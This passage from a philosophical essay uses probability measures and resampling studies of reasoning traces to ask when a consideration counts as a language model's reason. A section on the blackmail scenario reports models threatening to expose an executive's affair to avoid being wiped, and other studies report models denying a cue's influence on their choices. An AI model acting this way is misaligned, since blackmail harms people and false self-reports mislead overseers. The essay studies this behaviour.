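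Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the agent must do otherwise *in response to* the reason. That is surely what they have in mind. But in a one-token answer the consideration does its work by changing the probabilities, and the draw that follows is blind to it. Responding to a reason therefore has to mean that the reason moves the probabilities. Let *p* be the probability of "yes" without a consideration C, and let *p<sub>C</sub>* be its probability with C. The shift that C produces, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of an answer divided by the probability of its absence), is

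$$\Delta(C) = \log\frac{p_C}{1-p_C} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the applicant who has led a team, Δ is 0.81. For the program that ignores the application, Δ is zero for every consideration, even though the program can always "do otherwise". On this restatement, the further Δ is from zero in the direction a consideration favours, the more the model reacts to that consideration.

Reactivity in this sense may differ between considerations and between kinds of answer, so one has to measure it separately for each. Roy and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3 both to score résumés for a software job out of 100 and to say whether to shortlist them. The average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when they removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones, yet the model shortlisted every version every time. At temperature 0, a real shift in the probabilities can also stay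 hidden, since the output is the same whether "shortlist" has a probability of 99% or 60%.

### Direction, strength and rebuttal

Fischer and Ravizza's interview is imaginary, but anyone with access to a model can conduct something like it by editing the prompt and watching the probabilities. Their requirement of an intelligible pattern suggests three marks that a shift should have if the consideration is working as a reason:

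- **Direction.** The shift goes the way the consideration points, and we can tell which way that is without looking at the shift.
- **Strength.** A stronger version of the consideration produces a larger shift.
- **Rebuttal.** The shift shrinks when the prompt also contains something that undermines the consideration.

Here is how the interview model might behave if team leadership had all three:

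| What the application says | Probability of "yes" | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about leadership | 40% | |
| She has led a team | 60% | +0.81 |
| She has led a team of fifty for six years | 75% | +1.50 |
| She has led a team, but a referee writes that she led it in name only | 45% | +0.20 |

A crude program that adds 0.81 to the log-odds for the words "led a team" and subtracts 0.61 for the words "in name only" would produce exactly the figure in the last row. It would also mark down an applicant who wrote that her last employer was a charity in name only. To distinguish this program from a model that treats the referee's remark as a rebuttal, we have to add the sentence about the team to two prompts, one with the remark and one without. The sentence adds 0.81 both times in the crude program, but it adds less when the remark is present in a model that treats the remark as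 a rebuttal.

The position of a résumé fits these marks poorly. Being listed second doesn't make a candidate better, so position gives no reason for the shift to favour either candidate, and the measured effects differ in direction. Roy and colleagues found an advantage for later candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that five models favoured the candidate listed first, by as much as any demographic effect they measured. *Beyond the Name* (2026) also reports a heavy preference for the first candidate when models must choose, but seven of its nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time when ties were allowed. The frequent ties suggest that position acts as a tie-breaker, much like the shoppers' habit of taking the item on the right. However, Roy and colleagues' pairs were not ties, and position still affected the verdict.

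Position can sometimes be a reason. Shops often put their best products at the top of a page, and a buyer who knows this has some reason to look there first. The rebuttal mark can test whether a model is reasoning that way, because the advantage of a top position should disappear once the model learns that the order means nothing. According to *GYROval* (2026), telling models that the options are in random order does not eliminate the bias. In the shopping study, an instruction to ignore position reduced the advantage of the top row from 0.659 to 0.420, and the equivalent price cut fell from about 29% to about 19%. An instruction to ignore position differs from evidence that position is uninformative, but a model that used position only as evidence should show little of the advantage in either case.

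Strength alone would not have distinguished position from a reason. In Roy and colleagues' lists of four, an option's advantage grew steadily towards the end of the list, just as a reason's influence grows with its strength.

A consideration may be working as a reason even when it shifts the odds in the wrong direction. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, gave five families of models forced choices such as whether to save six old people or five young ones. They then added a short cue favouring one group, or the matching cue for the other, and sampled the answers at temperature 1. On the life-saving task the cues moved the choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point when the researchers reran the unchanged prompts. But 17.7% of the significant effects went in the opposite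 direction to the cue. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they often described the cue as pressure to discriminate and then leaned the other way.

The shift has the wrong direction if we describe the consideration as "most people would save the young", but the right direction if we describe it as "somebody is pushing me to discriminate". The marks therefore apply to a consideration under a description, and the experimenter has to find the description under which the model's behaviour makes sense. The danger is that a sufficiently inventive experimenter could find one for almost any shift. Strength and rebuttal help guard against this. If the model really is resisting pressure, a pushier cue should backfire more, and a credible sign that nobody cares about the outcome should stop the backfiring.

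### A wish that passes every test

Suppose the recruiter adds a sentence to the prompt saying she would love this applicant to get an interview, and the probability of "yes" rises from 40% to 60%. If she says instead that she would be overjoyed, it rises to 70%. If she then adds that she was thinking of somebody else, it drops back to 40%. Her wish therefore has all three marks. The direction of the effect, at least, is realistic, because Blandfort and colleagues used a sentence stating the user's own preference as one of their cues, and social pressure of this kind had the strongest effects in their life-saving task when models answered without reasoning first.

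The recruiter's wish may have been the model's reason for saying yes. It isn't a good reason to interview anybody, but motivating reasons needn't be good ones. The corrupt Chancellor was moved by her husband's profits. But the pattern doesn't settle the question, because two quite different agents would show it. Two jurors might both vote with the foreman more often the more plainly he wants a conviction, and stop doing so when they learn that he was talking about another trial. The first votes guilty to please him. The second never thinks about his wishes and believes that she is weighing the evidence, but his manner affects how the evidence strikes her. We would say that the foreman's wish was the first juror's reason for voting guilty, but that he only influenced the second.

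The difference is whether the juror took the foreman's wish to count in favour of her vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a motivating reason will also be a premise in the agent's practical reasoning, if she does any. We cannot detect this difference from the output probabilities for the final answer, because they are the same for both jurors.

One way to find out whether an influence was a reason is to ask the model, as Blandfort and colleagues did in a follow-up question after the choice. In 78% of the trials with a significant backfire, the model identified the cue correctly but denied that it had made any difference. Most of these denials came from GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek, which had fewer backfires, admitted the effect 92% of the time. A cue can therefore influence a choice even when the model denies it. The influence might not have been a reason, as with the second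 juror, or the model may just be bad at reporting on itself. Roy and colleagues likewise found that their models' stated justifications often did not match their decisions. Fischer and Ravizza's interview would have the same problem if it relied only on what the agent says.

Some philosophers would count a consideration as a reason even if it did not serve as a premise. Silver, in *Group Action Without Group Minds*, argues that sensitivity to reasons makes behaviour an action. Mental states matter because they make that sensitivity possible in people. In a company the members can make it possible, so a company can act for motivating reasons without having a mind. On this view a language model would not need beliefs to have reasons, but something in it would still have to appreciate considerations and weigh them. The marks are evidence that something in the model does this, though the second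 juror shows that such evidence can mislead.

Requiring much more than this would be a mistake. Emma Borg, whom Mölder (2025) interviews in *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, distinguishes two things that psychologists mean by a heuristic. One is a habit that makes no appeal to reasons, and the other is a rule of thumb that uses a little evidence and ignores the rest. She thinks that using a rule of thumb can be perfectly rational and responsive to reasons. A preference for the second résumé resembles the habit. A model that has learned to favour team leaders, but knows little else about management, resembles someone using a rule of thumb, so a candidate's experience leading a team can still be its reason.

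### When the answer goes the other way

Suppose that team leadership has all three marks and that the model weighs it. The answer is still no in 400 of 1,000 runs. These are *minority draws*, runs that give the less probable answer. The network processed the same sentence in the same way before every draw, so one might think that if team leadership is a reason for the 600 invitations, it must also be a reason for the 400 rejections.

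Paul Humphreys, whose mouse with two carcinogens came up earlier, offers a better way to put it. He divides the causes of a chancy event into *contributing* causes, which raise its probability, and *counteracting* causes, which lower it. An explanation then takes the form "this happened because of these causes, despite those". The team raises the probability of "yes" and so lowers the probability of "no". A yes comes about because of the team, and a no comes about despite it. (The team could not cause a no in the way that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, because a one-token answer leaves no room for intermediate events.)

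So the model can take a consideration into account in every run, even though it is the reason for only some of the answers. The same happens with people. In the encyclopedia's example, a joke being funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. A person who weighs both and keeps quiet has considered how funny the joke is, but that is not why she kept quiet.

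The prompt often contains something else that could be the reason for the "no", such as a gap in the applicant's employment record. Suppose "no" has a probability of 40% when the prompt mentions both the team and the gap, 25% when only the gap is deleted, and 60% when only the team is deleted. The rejection then happened because of the gap and despite the team. If the gap also has the marks of a reason, the rejected applicant can learn what counted against her.

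We can't always find a model's reason for rejecting a job applicant among the facts in her application. Suppose that deleting any one of them makes "no" more probable or leaves its probability unchanged. Then each fact counted in her favor or was neutral, and the model still rejected her. The reason might be something she lacks. If the job description asks for experience with budgets and she has none, we can delete that requirement from the prompt and see whether "no" becomes less probable. But we can't treat every absent merit as a reason. Winning a Nobel Prize would probably have helped her too, and nobody would say that the model rejected her because she hadn't won one.

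The model might also have a general tendency to say no, perhaps because its trainers rewarded it for rejecting most applicants. This would help explain why 40% of the runs end in rejection, so it would be an explanatory reason for the answer. But it is a fact about the model, not a consideration the model weighed.

If none of these turns up a reason, the no was not given for any reason. People produce acts like this too. In *The Fallibility Paradox*, Sripada (2019) describes Fei, who does a thousand trials of the Stroop task. On each trial she sees the name of a colour printed in ink of a different colour, and has to respond to either the word or the ink and ignore the other. She tries equally hard every time but makes four mistakes. On a standard psychological model of such tasks, a noisy process drifts towards one of two responses. Attention pushes it strongly towards the correct response,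 but noise occasionally carries it to the wrong one.

Sripada uses the case of Fei to argue against Fischer and Ravizza. The process behind Fei's responses is extremely responsive to reasons on every trial, so their theory seems to make her responsible for four mistakes that she was bound to make at some point. A defender might say that a different mechanism produced the mistakes, because her goals and values produced only the correct responses. Sripada replies that separating the mechanisms this way in effect replaces the theory with one on which what matters is whether an act expresses the agent's values.

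This distinction also applies to a sampled answer. How a model responds to reasons is a property of its output distributions across many prompts, so a model is just as responsive when it gives an unlikely answer as when it gives a likely one. Whether a particular answer was given for a reason also depends on which answer the run produced. Fei's four mistakes came from a mechanism that responds to reasons, but no reason favoured them. The same is true of the rejection of an applicant when nothing in the prompt counted against them.

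Most minority draws fall between Fei's mistakes and an ordinary decision. If the model says no when the probability of "no" was 40%, and the employment gap played a large part, the answer resembles the act of a weak-willed shoplifter, who steals because he wants the goods, despite knowing better. If the gap only raises the probability of "no" from 0.05% to 0.1% and the model says no, the gap is still a contributing cause by Humphreys's division, and it doubled the chance of rejection. But most people would call this answer a slip, because the model's weighing of the application almost entirely favored "yes".

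## Where chance enters a model's reasoning

So far, the interview model has answered with a single token. Many current models first write a reasoning trace, which can run to hundreds of sentences, and the software samples that text token by token too. Two runs on the same application can differ in which facts the model writes about, what it concludes from them, and which answer the software samples at the end. Philosophers have debated at which of these points chance could enter without undermining a decision.

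### Chance before the verdict and chance after it

Dennett, in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), begins with a harmless kind of chance. A shopper wants a can of tomato soup and must choose from several hundred identical ones. If a random event in her nervous system determines which can she reaches for, we can still explain what she is doing equally well. Some of the randomness in a language model is like this. The draw may determine whether the model writes "Yes" or "Yes, invite her", a difference that doesn't matter to the recruiter.

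Dennett then looks for a place where chance would matter to a libertarian about free will. Jones is finishing her dissertation and has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. Considerations A to F occur to her, such as the salaries and the quality of the students, and she chooses Swarthmore on that basis. Just after she phones to accept, consideration G occurs to her, and she realises that she would have chosen Chicago if she had thought of it in time. Suppose it was a matter of chance that she didn't. Then even someone who knew all her beliefs and desires could have predicted her decision only conditionally, depending on whether G would occur to her in time. But either choice makes sense afterwards, because A to F support Swarthmore and A to G support Chicago.

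On this two-stage model, a partly random "consideration-generator" produces considerations, and the agent discards the irrelevant ones and reasons from the rest to a decision. Dennett thinks it would be insane to want a coin toss to intervene after deliberation had already identified the best option. He also concedes that a computer's random number generator would work just as well as real indeterminism. So for this purpose it doesn't matter whether a language model's randomness is genuine or simulated.

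The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes a more careful version by the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which chance may affect only which of certain beliefs come to mind. These are beliefs whose coming to mind the agent would not control even in a deterministic world. Once she has judged which option is best, that judgement may determine her decision. Mele argues that she keeps nearly all of her *proximal control*, the control she has when her behaviour results fairly directly from her own states. She also gains *ultimate control*, because nothing outside her was ever sufficient for the decision.

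The encyclopedia's objection is that it isn't up to Jones which beliefs happen to come to mind, and if those beliefs settle her decision, it is hard to see why the decision is up to her. This is a serious problem for a theory of freedom, but it matters less if we only want to know Jones's reasons, since A to F are still the considerations she acted on.

McCall and Lowe treat deliberation as a continuous indeterministic process, in which chance affects the weighing of considerations and isn't confined to one moment. They reply to the critic Neil Levy that such weighing can still be based on reasons. A sampled trace is closer to their picture than to Dennett's, because the software draws the tokens of "but this post is fairly junior" in the same way as it draws the tokens that first raise the subject of leadership. But chance in which considerations come up and chance in the verdict have different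 consequences for an applicant, even when they produce the same percentages.

### The same 60% from different traces

Suppose the interview model now writes a trace, and the application says that the applicant has led a team. The model takes up this fact in half of its traces. When it does, it says yes 80% of the time. When it doesn't, it says yes 40% of the time, as it would if the application had not mentioned the team. The law of total probability gives the overall figure:

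$$P(\text{yes}) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$$

Other models could reach the same figure by other routes:

| Share of traces that take up the team | "Yes" when they do | "Yes" when they do not | "Yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | | 60% |
| Half | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| One third | 100% | 40% | 60% |

In the first row, the model always considers the team, and chance then affects its answer. Dennett thought nobody could want chance at that point. In the last row, the model always answers yes if it considers the team, and chance affects only whether it does, as with Jones and consideration G. Someone who counts only the answers cannot tell the three models apart.

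In 1,000 runs of the middle row, the model issues 600 invitations, 400 after traces that consider the team and 200 after traces that don't. If the fact works only through the trace, it cannot be the reason for those 200, which the model would issue at the same rate to people who had never led anything. It is more plausibly the reason for the other 400, where it doubled the probability of yes. The earlier lower bound of one third on the probability that the team made the difference averages the bounds for these two groups, which are one half for the 400 and zero for the 200.

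The rejections also fall into two groups. When the model answered with one token, every rejection was despite the team's experience. Now only 100 of the 400 are. In the other 300, the model never considered that experience, so those applicants could complain that the model overlooked it rather than that it gave it too little weight.

However, reading the traces and counting is not enough to establish the 80% and the 40%. A model that is already leaning towards yes may be more inclined to write about an applicant's good points, in which case the sentence about the team would accompany a yes without making it more likely. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from traces about job applications. When a trace contains the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the answer is no 99% of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect because the earlier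 text has already settled the answer.

### Resampling from the middle of a trace

The remedy is to cut a trace just before a certain sentence and run the model many times from that point. Every run starts from the same text, and only the random draw determines which sentence comes next. So if runs that write the original sentence end differently from runs that write something else, no common cause in the earlier text can explain the difference. This is like van Inwagen's replays of Alice's decision, except that here the experimenter can restart from any point.

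Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this to mathematics. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence they ran the model 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They then discarded the runs in which the model had replaced the sentence with one that meant much the same, and compared the final answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

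$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here *P<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of outcome *i* without the sentence and *Q<sub>i</sub>* is its probability with it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. In the middle row of the table above, "yes" has a probability of 40% without the thought about the team and 80% with it, which gives a divergence of 0.38 using natural logarithms.

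One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts from the fact that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, and heads for the answer 20. Its chance of ending up right declines steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth it proposes converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, jumps. (The leading digit 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three places.)

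An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model after that sentence and make it answer at once. By that measure the thirteenth sentence looks unimportant, because the model has not yet done the conversion. Across the 20 traces, forced answers changed most after sentences that carry out calculations, while sentences that make plans or express doubt about earlier steps mattered more under resampling. This is because the model nearly always carries out a calculation once it has decided on it, so the calculation changes the answer only in the way the plan had already made likely.

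In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) partially checked these results by running Qwen3 models 50 times from every step of traces on mathematical problems. They also found that expressions of uncertainty matter a great deal in traces that end correctly. But when their smallest model ran in its thinking mode, which produces long traces, calculations were also among the steps that most often mattered. They warn that testing every step separately produces many false alarms in a trace of several hundred steps, so they look instead for lasting changes in the answer's probability. Few steps matter by that stricter standard.

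The two groups do not measure quite the same thing. Bogdan and colleagues compare writing a sentence with writing something different. Du and colleagues compare it with whatever the model would have gone on to do on average, which may include writing the same thing. Let *m* be the probability that the model takes up the team, *a* the probability of yes if it does, and *b* the probability of yes if it does not. The first comparison gives *a* − *b*. For the second, the probability before the sentence is *ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*, so the gain from writing it is

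$$a - [ma + (1-m)b] = (1-m)(a-b)$$

With the numbers in the middle row, the first comparison gives 40 percentage points and the second gives 20. If the model considered the team in 95% of its traces, the first would still give 40 points, but the second would give only 2. The second comparison measures how much luck was involved in the thought coming up, so it gives a low score to a thought that was almost certain to occur, however much depends on it.

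This affects what Du and colleagues can conclude from another result. With thinking mode on, the share of traces with a better than even chance of a correct answer before the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They say these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But every run from that starting point still includes a complete trace, and the model may need all of it, just as a student who always does long division correctly still has to work through each problem.

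### Self-preservation and blackmail

*Thought Branches* applies the method, previously used on mathematics, to decisions. Macar and colleagues used a scenario designed by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, in which a model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a consulting firm's email. Alex learns from the messages that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he is having an affair which would destroy his marriage if it came out. Models sometimes threaten to expose him, and their traces often contain statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A reader would naturally take such a sentence as the model's reason.

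For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail and ran the model 100 times from each sentence, at a temperature of 0.7. Another language model sorted the outcomes into explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception, professional appeals and acceptance of the shutdown.

The measure from *Thought Anchors* gave roughly the same importance to every type of sentence here. Macar and colleagues suspected this was because a model often restates a deleted idea a few sentences later. They therefore measured an idea's *resilience*, the number of rounds of deletion it survives. They deleted the sentence, let the model continue, and looked in the new text for the sentence closest in meaning. If it was close enough, they cut the text there and repeated the process until the idea failed to return. They then recalculated importance using only the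 runs in which the idea never came back.

Statements about survival had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them altogether hardly changed what the models did (KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that form a plan, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

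A divergence of 0.002 is easier to picture with only two outcomes. If one outcome's probability is close to 50% and moves by a small amount δ, the divergence is approximately 2δ². A divergence of 0.002 therefore means δ ≈ 0.032, or about three percentage points. The reported range corresponds to shifts of about two to four points. The move from 60% to 40% in the original interview example gives a divergence of 0.081, about 40 times 0.002.

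The conversion is rough because the researchers used several outcome categories, and the same divergence can come from other changes, such as an outcome's probability rising from 1% to 1.7%. The divergence also doesn't show whether removing the sentences made blackmail more or less common. Two batches of 100 runs from the same point often differ by more than three percentage points by chance alone, so the figure is informative only as an average over many sentences.

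The method might have exaggerated the effect. It selects runs by what happened later, keeping only those in which the idea never returns, and these probably include a disproportionate number in which Alex accepts the shutdown. The measured effect is tiny even with this possible bias, which strengthens the finding that the effect is small.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the declarations are rationalisations, but call this a null finding that doesn't settle whether the models are trying to preserve themselves. Their caution is justified for two reasons. First, the emails announcing the shutdown remain in the prompt in every run, even when the model's sentence "My survival takes precedence" is deleted. If the threat of being wiped influences the model, it can still do so without that sentence. Testing the effect of the threat would require changing the emails. Second, sentences that the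 researchers put in another category may also express the goal of self-preservation. One of their examples of a planning sentence proposes to expose the affair "unless he cancels the wipe". A model that writes this has a plan to prevent its own shutdown, whether or not it says that it values its survival.

So the experiment gives good evidence that announcing a reason had little influence on the decision, but only weak evidence about whether the consideration behind that reason influenced it. People are often in the same position. A man who tells himself that he owes it to his family to take a job might have taken it without telling himself this, and concern for his family may still be the reason he took it.

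### Putting a thought into the model's trace

Dennett remarks that nobody can predict whether G will occur to Jones unless somebody draws her attention to it. Experimenters have often done the equivalent with language models, writing a sentence into the reasoning trace and seeing what the model does next. Macar and colleagues call the edit *off-policy* if the model would be unlikely to write that sentence at that point. An *on-policy* edit uses a sentence that the model produced there in one of many attempts.

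Researchers compared sentences inserted from elsewhere with sentences resampled from the model at the same point in its reasoning, using the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Those written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from other traces by the same model changed the outcome very little on average. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the sentence were absent after 24.5% of the handwritten insertions but only 11.4% of the resampled ones.

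An experimenter who relied on handwritten edits might therefore conclude that a model's reasoning does not influence its decision, when the model merely ignored a sentence that did not fit. But handwritten and resampled sentences may differ in more than their origin. A typical handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could apply to any idea. In one resampled example, the model had been considering whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the inserted sentence was "However, that's speculative." This identifies what is wrong with the idea, so it is a better objection as well as a more natural one.

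The pattern also differs on mathematical problems, where models ignored only 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of resampled ones. The resampled sentences still scored slightly higher on the average measure of local effect. The researchers suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

### Influences that no sentence mentions

The middle row of the table rests on the assumption that the team has no influence on traces that do not mention it. Macar and colleagues' third experiment is a reason to doubt such assumptions. They gave a model multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked one trace in which the model gave the hinted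 answer without mentioning the hint.

Next, Macar and colleagues cut each of these traces after its first sentence, pasted that sentence into a prompt without the hint, and ran the model 100 times from there. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more of the trace they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. They call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly changes many small choices about which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint.

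The gradual climb would be more convincing with a control. Any trace that ends in B contains more of the argument for B as it goes on, so transplanting it would probably move a model towards B even if no hint had been involved. The climb shows that the written reasoning can move a model towards B even if that model never saw the hint. The drop in "Wait" is better evidence that the hint changed the writing, because it comes from comparing traces with and without hints.

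Their last experiment resembles the interview example. Qwen3-8B read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and answered yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. The researchers chose eight prompts on which its answers varied, averaging 46.3% yes, and generated 500 traces for each résumé and each version of the candidate's name. They ran the model once from every sentence, grouped the sentences by meaning, and pooled thousands of these runs to get an estimate for each group.

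For one résumé, sentences like "He's managed teams, projects, and budgets" raised the probability of yes by 3.6 percentage points. For another, sentences noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. The reminder that the question is only whether to interview was among the strongest influences towards yes, adding 7.5 points for one résumé. That reminder concerns the standard to apply, not the candidate, so a sentence can substantially change the probability of a decision without stating a reason for it.

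These effects are much smaller than the 40 points in the invented example. Part of the gap arises because the researchers compared the probability just after a sentence with the probability just before it, when the model might have been about to write something similar anyway. This may also explain why "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the sentences that raised the chance of a yes for four of the eight résumés, even though the researchers report that calling a candidate overqualified tends to lead to a no. Perhaps the model was about to raise a firmer objection, so writing a tentative one instead made a yes more likely.

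The names mattered too, though models virtually never mention race or gender in these traces. Sentences that appeared more often for candidates with Black women's names than for those with white men's names also tended to push the model towards yes, with a modest correlation of 0.25. In a separate analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between the two groups, although the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

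In Dennett's model, moral education could adjust the probabilities of the consideration-generator without determining what it produces. A name on a résumé seems to affect a language model in a similar way, by making it more likely to think of certain strengths. The candidate's experience may then be the model's reason for inviting her, in a trace that discusses nothing else. Her name changed the odds that her experience would come up, but as far as the text shows, the model didn't weigh the name itself. An employer who reads only that trace will find a good reason for the invitation and no sign of the bias.

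### One reason among many the model might have written

A trace that cites the applicant's team could easily have cited something else, but this alone does not rule out the team as the reason for that run's answer. Jones's reasons for choosing Swarthmore were A to F, although she might have thought of G. If the model could have given a hundred different arguments for a yes, each run still contains only one of them, and the question is whether that argument influenced the answer.

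Resampling can give the wrong answer to this question when another reason can replace the one being tested. Suppose again that the application mentions both a team and a budget, and that the model tends to base its answer on the first strong point it writes down. A trace with either point leads to a yes 60% of the time, and a trace with neither does so 10% of the time. In one run the model writes about the team, doesn't mention the budget, and answers yes. If we resample from just before it wrote about the team and keep only the runs where it writes something else, the model writes about the budget instead and answers yes as often as before. The point about the team gets an importance of zero, the same as an idle remark.

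Lewis's theory could not solve this problem for a one-token answer, because his chains of dependence need an event in between. The trace is such an event, like Suzy's rock in mid-air. The model would almost certainly not have written about a team if the application had not mentioned one. Once the trace is finished, with the team as its only strong point, a yes is six times as likely as it would be without that point. The answer depends on the trace, and the trace depends on the fact about the team, so the team is a cause of this yes on Lewis's theory, if a factor of six counts as large enough. No such chain links the budget to the answer, because the model never mentioned the budget.

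Measuring the second link requires removing the thought from the finished trace and leaving everything else unchanged. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It criticises the resampling in *Thought Anchors* because it takes a lot of compute and is not "local", since new traces replace the one under study. Its own method attributes each part of the text the model actually wrote to earlier parts. The disadvantage is that the model might never have written a trace with that sentence missing, and the handwritten edits show that such text may have little effect on a model.

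*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes replacing a reasoning step with a corrupted one, letting the model continue freely, and checking how often a trace that had succeeded then fails. Models often recovered, which the paper interprets as redundancy among the steps, though it tested only ten questions. Recovery shows that the model could do without the step, but the model may still have relied on it in the original run.

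It is also hard to tell from the text which sentences affected the answer. Du and colleagues describe two sentences from one trace on a geometry problem. The first, about a possible error in setting up the problem and a decision to check, left the probability of the model's eventual answer unchanged. The second, about a possible error in the coordinates of point A, raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered, the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell far short of the best performance the measurements would allow. A model they trained for the task did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer and poorly on those that ended in the right one.

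## How large a shift counts as being moved

In the résumé experiment, sentences about managing teams raised one candidate's probability of an interview by 3.6 percentage points. That is an influence, but many people would hesitate to say that his experience moved the model to say yes. They would hesitate less at 20 points and hardly at all at 90. If being moved by a consideration depends on how far it shifts the odds, we need a way to measure the shift, and perhaps a minimum size for it to count.

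### Three cases

Suppose the screening model does two other jobs besides deciding on interviews. It flags applications that may be fraudulent, and it asks some applicants for references. In each job, one consideration makes an output more probable:

- The model flags an application 1% of the time if the dates of two jobs overlap, and 0.1% of the time if they do not.
- It invites an applicant 60% of the time if she has led a team, and 40% of the time if the application does not mention one.
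- It asks for references 99% of the time if the post involves children, and 90% of the time otherwise.

| Measure | Fraud flag | Interview | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increase at all? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ratio of the probabilities | 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.9 | 20 | 9 |
| Does the most likely answer change? | No | Yes | No |
| Lowest possible probability of necessity | 90% | 33% | 9% |
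| Odds ratio | 10.1 | 2.25 | 11 |
| KL divergence (with, relative to without) | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.071 |

The odds ratio is the factor by which the consideration multiplies the odds of the answer. Its logarithm is the shift in log-odds used earlier, which was 0.81 for the interview.

The interview has the largest difference, the fraud flag has the largest ratio, and the references have the largest odds ratio. Only the interview meets a threshold of ten percentage points, the cut-off that Macar and colleagues used to select their questions about hints. Only the fraud flag meets a threshold of a tenfold increase, as in Lewis's examples of "very much less". If the odds had to triple, every case would count except the interview, which is probably the case where most people would most readily say that the consideration moved the model.

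### What each measure is good for

The lowest threshold counts any increase in probability, which is the simple inequality the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to introduce probabilistic causation. All three cases meet it, but so do many trivial edits. Almost any edit to a prompt changes the logits slightly, so adding a comma would count as moving the model towards yes about half the time. We could exclude commas by requiring the marks of a reason (direction, strength and rebuttal), but a consideration that raised the probability from 40% to 40.1% would still count if it showed those marks on that small scale.

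The ratio is useful when an output has already occurred and we want to know what to credit. Out of a million applications with overlapping dates, the model flags about 10,000, and it would have flagged about 1,000 without the overlaps, so nine flags in ten are extra. The lowest possible probability of necessity depends only on the ratio, so the two measures always rank cases in the same order. Both have the same trouble with common answers as Lewis's clause. A rule that required the probability to more than double could never credit a consideration with an answer that the model already gives half of the time.

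The difference is useful for planning because it gives the net change per 1,000 runs: 9 more fraud flags, 200 more interviews and 90 more requests for references.

The odds ratio shows the same size of effect whether we measure an answer or its absence. Working with children multiplies the odds of asking for references by 11 and divides the odds of not asking by 11. For a one-token yes or no at temperature 1, the logarithm of the odds ratio is the change in the gap between the two logits, so the ratio measures how strongly a consideration affects the logits, whatever the starting probability. But a consideration with a large odds ratio may change very few answers, since a rise from 0.001% to 0.01% has an odds ratio of about 10.

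A change in the most likely answer matters if the company runs the model many times on each application. Suppose it takes the majority answer from 101 runs. Applicants who have led a team then get an interview about 98% of the time, compared with about 2% for those who have not. The majority verdicts on fraud and references stay the same with or without the consideration. For a single run, though, this test has the defect described earlier, that its result depends only on which side of 50% the probabilities fall.

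The KL divergence can compare distributions over any number of answers. It measures how much evidence one run gives, on average, that the consideration was in the prompt. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 37 runs for the interview, 42 for the references and 213 for the fraud flag. But the divergence has no sign, so it does not show whether the consideration favoured the answer. It also depends on which distribution comes first. The table takes the distribution with the consideration relative to the one without. *Thought Anchors* uses the reverse order, which gives 0.007 for the fraud flag, 0.081 for the interview and 0.144 for the references. The references would therefore fall below a threshold of 0.1 in the table's order and above it in the reverse order.

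The references are a difficult case because two reasonable questions about them have opposite answers. Almost all the requests would have happened anyway, so few of them are due to the children. But in nine out of ten runs where the model would otherwise have failed to ask, it now asks. The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed a measure that captures this, which she called causal power. It divides the difference by the room left for improvement:

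$$\frac{p - q}{1 - q}$$

Here *p* is the probability with the consideration and *q* the probability without it. The result is 0.9% for the fraud flag, 33% for the interview and 90% for the references, which reverses the order by ratio.

### An argument for percentage points

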